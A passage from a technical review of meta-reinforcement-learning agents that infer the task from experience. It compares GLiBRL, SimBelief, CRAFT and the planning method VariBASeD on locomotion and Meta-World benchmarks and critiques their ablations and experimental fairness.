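The corridor's problem hardly arises in the experiments because their rewards are dense. On three locomotion tasks, You and Kurniawati trained GLiBRL and PEARL with SAC for one million steps, and VariBAD, RL² and the transformer agent TrMRL with PPO for ten million. Over five seeds, GLiBRL matched or outperformed the PPO agents, by a factor of up to 1.5, and outperformed PEARL by a factor of up to 1.8.

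The tenfold reduction in data is weak evidence for exact inference because SAC, unlike PPO, reuses old data. You and Kurniawati argue that the PPO agents cannot easily switch to SAC because their encoders depend on the order of the data. But Dorfman and colleagues' off-policy version of VariBAD had already achieved much of the reduction. The comparison with PEARL is fairer because both agents use SAC, though PEARL also gets a lower return because it acts on a single sampled task.

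On Meta-World, GLiBRL used PPO and trained for 20 million steps on ML10 and 50 million on ML45, with ten seeds. It had the highest overall success rate on the test tasks of both benchmarks. The agents are closer when ranked on individual tasks. The table shows the rank of each of the seven agents, averaged over training and the five test tasks, where 1 is best. ECET is another agent that learns from its history without an explicit belief.

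| Agent | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| ECET | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | 3.94 | 3.83 |

GLiBRL's advantage on ML45 comes mainly from locking and unlocking doors, where its mean ranks were 1.25 and 1.42. It shared last place on closing a box. On ML10 it was best at closing a door but only fifth at sweeping an object into a hole. VariBAD ranked last or joint last on both benchmarks. You and Kurniawati took the results for AMAGO, TrMRL and ECET from an earlier paper, but reimplemented VariBAD for Meta-World with its published settings. Other researchers have found VariBAD sensitive to its settings.

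All the test tasks are of kinds that do not occur in training, so even a perfect posterior would not guarantee success on them.

The ablations suggest that the form of the policy's input matters at least as much as whether inference is exact. All of the versions used the same exact inference, but success on ML10 was low when the policy received the raw posterior means or learned its own transformation of them. Dividing the means by their length provided most of the improvement.

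Learning the noise level, rather than fixing it in advance as the earlier method ALPaCA does, greatly reduced errors in predicted transitions. But more accurate predictions did not always bring more success. On ML10, a simpler noise model gave less accurate predictions but a higher success rate, and the same was true of the full model on ML45. You and Kurniawati suspect that a more successful agent reaches situations that are harder to predict. None of the ablations directly measures the benefit of exact inference, which would require replacing the exact posterior with a variational one while keeping the features and the policy.

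### Recognising the future instead of reconstructing it

A decoder has to predict every part of an observation, including parts that have nothing to do with the task. A contrastive objective asks less of the encoder. The network receives a history $h$, the observation $x$ that really followed it, and several observations from other trajectories. It gives each candidate a score $f$ and minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(h,x)}}{\sum_j e^{f(h,x_j)}}.$$

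The loss falls as the true observation's score rises above the others. Choshen and Tamar's *ContraBAR* (2023) applies contrastive learning to Bayes-adaptive agents, and Zhang and Qian cite it as a way to improve the encoder's representations.

The best possible score is, up to a constant for each history, $\ln\big[p(x \mid h)/p(x)\big]$, so it depends on how much the history changes the probability of the observation. Across all tasks, a step onto the left end of the corridor gives a reward half the time. If the agent has already found the right end empty, the reward is certain, so the ratio is 2 for a reward and 0 for no reward. If it has visited neither end, both ratios are 1. The encoder can reach the best scores only if it retains whether the right end was empty, which is the information the belief must contain.

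This also removes one source of overconfidence. In the earlier example, tasks A and B give a signal with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. With a fixed decoder, VariBAD's best encoder favours B because B makes more cautious predictions. The ideal contrastive score uses the correct overall probability of 0.7 and does not have this bias.

But a contrastive encoder normally outputs a plain vector, with no variances and no decoder to turn it into a map of likely goals. Without a decoder, HyperX's reconstruction-error bonus can't be computed. The objective also doesn't separate useful from useless information. In the example of the lamp and the two doors, the lamp rule helps to recognise the true continuation, so training still rewards the encoder for storing it.

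### Making similar tasks look similar

With sparse rewards, reconstruction gives the encoder little reason to place related tasks near each other. Zhang and Qian's SimBelief adds a loss that does this directly. It measures the difference between tasks $i$ and $j$ as

$$d(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| + W_2(T_i, T_j) + \|I_i - I_j\|_1,$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $T$ the predicted distribution over next states. $W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last term compares inverse models, which predict the action that led from one state to the next. All three predictions use a compressed version of the state.

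In SimBelief's sparse version of the cheetah speed task, the cheetah earns a reward only when its speed is within 0.5 of the target. Tasks with targets of 1.0 and 1.2 are similar because their rewarded ranges, 0.5 to 1.5 and 0.7 to 1.7, mostly overlap. No speed in either range earns a reward when the target is 3.0. If the encoder places the first two tasks close together, a policy that has succeeded in one is likely to try a suitable speed in the other.

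Training then moves the distance between two latent beliefs towards $d(i,j)$. (The loss as printed subtracts $d$ from this distance without squaring the result. Since no gradient passes through $d$, minimising that expression would pull all beliefs together, so the intended loss is presumably the squared difference that similar methods use.)

Similarity alone would blur the details of the current task, so SimBelief also keeps a variational autoencoder with an ordinary Gaussian belief. The policy receives a mixture of the two beliefs. Equal weights worked best among three settings tried on the cheetah task. The designer chooses the weights and they do not change with the evidence, so the mixture is not a Bayesian posterior.

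SimBelief outperforms VariBAD and HyperX on sparse tasks. Its use of SAC may contribute to this advantage, but its similarity loss and latent model also seem to help. In an ablation, Zhang and Qian froze the latent dynamics and left only the autoencoder, as in VariBAD, while keeping the rest of the algorithm. Performance fell on all six tasks, most of all when the robot arm had to push an object or pick it up.

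SimBelief's autoencoder decodes only the past, which was one of the worst settings in VariBAD's ablations. The full agent can make up for this with one-step predictions in its latent model. If the agent without similarity also decoded only the past, it was a weak version of VariBAD, and SimBelief's ablation overstates how much similarity adds.

Zhang and Qian also tested unfamiliar tasks, such as goals on a semicircle of radius 1.2 after training on radius 1. SimBelief adapted more reliably than the other agents, but less reliably when the inverse model was removed. Zhang and Qian also prove that two tasks with a small difference $d$ have similar values under the same policy, which supports transferring a policy between them. The proof leaves out the discount factor and assumes that the latent vector contains all the relevant differences between tasks.

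### An encoder that reads no actions

If the encoder reads the agent's actions, what it learns about tasks may depend on the policy that chose those actions. Soufi Enavati and colleagues therefore leave actions out of their encoder, CRAFT, a transformer that reads states and rewards separately. One part relates each state to earlier states, another does the same for rewards, and a third uses the states to determine which past rewards matter now. CRAFT outputs a Gaussian over five latent coordinates and is trained with an ELBO on the next step.

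VariBAD omits actions from the encoder in some experiments, and often this loses no information. In the corridor, for example, the reward depends only on the cell where a step ends, so the encoder doesn't need the action. It does need actions if the tasks differ in their controls, so that pressing "left" moves the agent left in one task and right in the other. A move from cell 0 to cell 1 then results from pressing "right" in the first task and "left" in the second. If the policy presses both buttons equally often, the encoder cannot distinguish the tasks from states alone, but adding the action for a single move would be enough.

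Soufi Enavati and colleagues state the necessary assumption that past states roughly determine rewards and transitions even when the actions are unknown. They argue that it holds in Meta-World because a reliable controller carries out the agent's commands and the rewards depend on the outcome. An encoder of this kind could also learn from demonstrations without recorded actions, though they did not test this.

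They compared CRAFT on ML10 with VariBAD and with SDVT, the agent that Lee and colleagues built from learned subtasks:

| Success rate on ML10 | CRAFT | CRAFT, also predicting states | SDVT | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of training task | 69% | 58% | 66% | 45% |
| Five kinds of test task | 19% | 18% | 24% | 10% |

CRAFT clearly beat VariBAD on average, though not on every task. On the task of reaching a target point, VariBAD succeeded 49% of the time and CRAFT 40%. CRAFT's largest gain was on a basketball task, where it succeeded 66% of the time and VariBAD 17%. CRAFT led SDVT by only three percentage points on the training tasks, although Soufi Enavati and colleagues describe its lead on those tasks as considerable. SDVT was ahead on the test tasks, which they credit to its virtual training, and they suggest adding this training to CRAFT.

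Training the decoder to predict states as well as rewards lowered success, which is consistent with Zintgraf and colleagues' choice to predict only rewards for simulated robots. Soufi Enavati and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the state decoder uses actions their encoder never sees. The experiments do not test CRAFT with actions or a recurrent version without them, so the gain over VariBAD may come from the transformer rather than from leaving out the actions.

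### Planning over imagined beliefs

VariBAD's policy has to learn the value of information from the returns of many training tasks. A planner can estimate it by imagining what the agent might find out. de Vries and colleagues do this in VariBASeD with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that follows many random samples, called particles, and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Each particle is one imagined future. Before every real action, VariBASeD does the following:

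1. Place $K$ particles at the current state and belief.
2. For each particle, draw an action from the policy, then draw a reward and a next state from the learned model.
3. Pass the imagined step to the encoder, which returns the belief the agent would then have.
4. Weight each particle by its reward and by the estimated value of its new state and belief.
5. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, so that good futures are copied and poor ones disappear.

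After $m$ imagined steps, the first actions of the surviving particles form an improved policy. The agent draws its real action from this policy, and the policy network learns to imitate the improved policy so that the next plan can start from better proposals. If every planning and imitation step were solved exactly, this procedure would converge to the Bayes-optimal policy.

In simplified form, the weight for one step is

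$$\exp\big(r + V(s', b') - V(s, b)\big).$$

Suppose the agent is at the start of the eight-step corridor, its learned values are exact, and its policy chooses left, right and staying equally often. Moving either way keeps the expected total at 5 and has weight 1. Staying lowers it to 4 and has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. After resampling, about 42% of the particles have moved left, 42% have moved right and 16% have stayed.

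If a particle continues to the right end, the model may draw either a reward or no reward there, and the encoder updates the belief. The remaining six steps are worth 6 if the model draws a reward and 3 if it doesn't, so the plan includes the option of turning round.

VariBASeD also corrects some errors in the learned belief. It samples possible tasks from the encoder's new belief, then reweights them by comparing that belief with the one obtained by applying one step of Bayes' rule to the previous belief. In the example of tasks A and B, the correct belief in A after a signal was 0.64, but VariBAD's best encoder gave 0.76. The correction would multiply the weight of A by about 0.85 and that of B by about 1.5, which restores the right proportions. VariBASeD treats the previous belief as exact, so the correction works only if that belief and the model's predictions are correct.

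Exponential weights are also risky because they favour variable outcomes. A guaranteed reward of 1 has weight $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, but a normally distributed reward with mean 0.8 and variance 1 has an average weight of $e^{1.3} \approx 3.7$. De Vries and colleagues therefore use the predicted mean reward. Imagined discoveries can cause the same problem. A particle that finds the goal at the first end has a next value of 6 instead of 3, so its weight is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as large. This may make searching look better than it is on average, but the experiments do not measure this effect.

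### Planning with a fixed belief

*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong and colleagues, 2025) also adds planning to VariBAD, for agents that learn from recorded data. According to de Vries and colleagues, it does not update the belief inside the plan.

In the corridor, a fixed belief need not do harm. Such a planner would not plan in advance to turn round, but if it updated its belief after actually stepping onto an empty end, its next plan would go the other way.

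The oracle bandit differs because its informative action has a lower immediate reward. While the winner is unknown, an ordinary machine gives an average reward of 1.4, and the oracle gives only 0.55. An agent that keeps its belief fixed while planning expects the same reward from the 19 later pulls whichever machine it chooses first, so it chooses an ordinary one. Over 20 pulls it would earn 82 on average, like posterior sampling, while an agent that updates its belief within the plan would earn 95.55.

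### What extra planning achieved

De Vries and colleagues tested VariBASeD with 30 seeds on two problems. In the gridworld, the agent has six episodes of ten steps to find a hidden goal and return to it. In the other, it has 20 attempts to find inputs that give high values of an unknown wave-shaped function.

More planning clearly helped in the gridworld. Budgets ranged from 8 particles looking one step ahead to 32 particles looking four steps ahead, or from 8 to 128 imagined steps before each real one. The smaller budgets did not reach optimal performance. Depth and particle number increased together, so the result does not show which mattered.

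In function optimisation, increasing the number of particles from 8 to 32 slightly reduced performance. De Vries and colleagues suggest that using few particles adds useful randomness to the agent's choices, and that using more makes it settle too early. There was also less to plan in this task, because all plans looked only one step ahead and the agent has no position to manage. Performance levelled off quickly and then declined slightly during training.

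Part of the argument for planning is that training on long histories takes a lot of computing time, while simulating more futures is easy to run in parallel on a graphics card. Most agents trained within a few hours on a consumer card. But the learning curves compare VariBASeD only with RL², which did not learn in this setup, possibly because of poor tuning. They include neither VariBAD nor VariBASeD's own policy network acting without a planner, so they don't show whether planning improves on a trained policy that acts directly on the belief.
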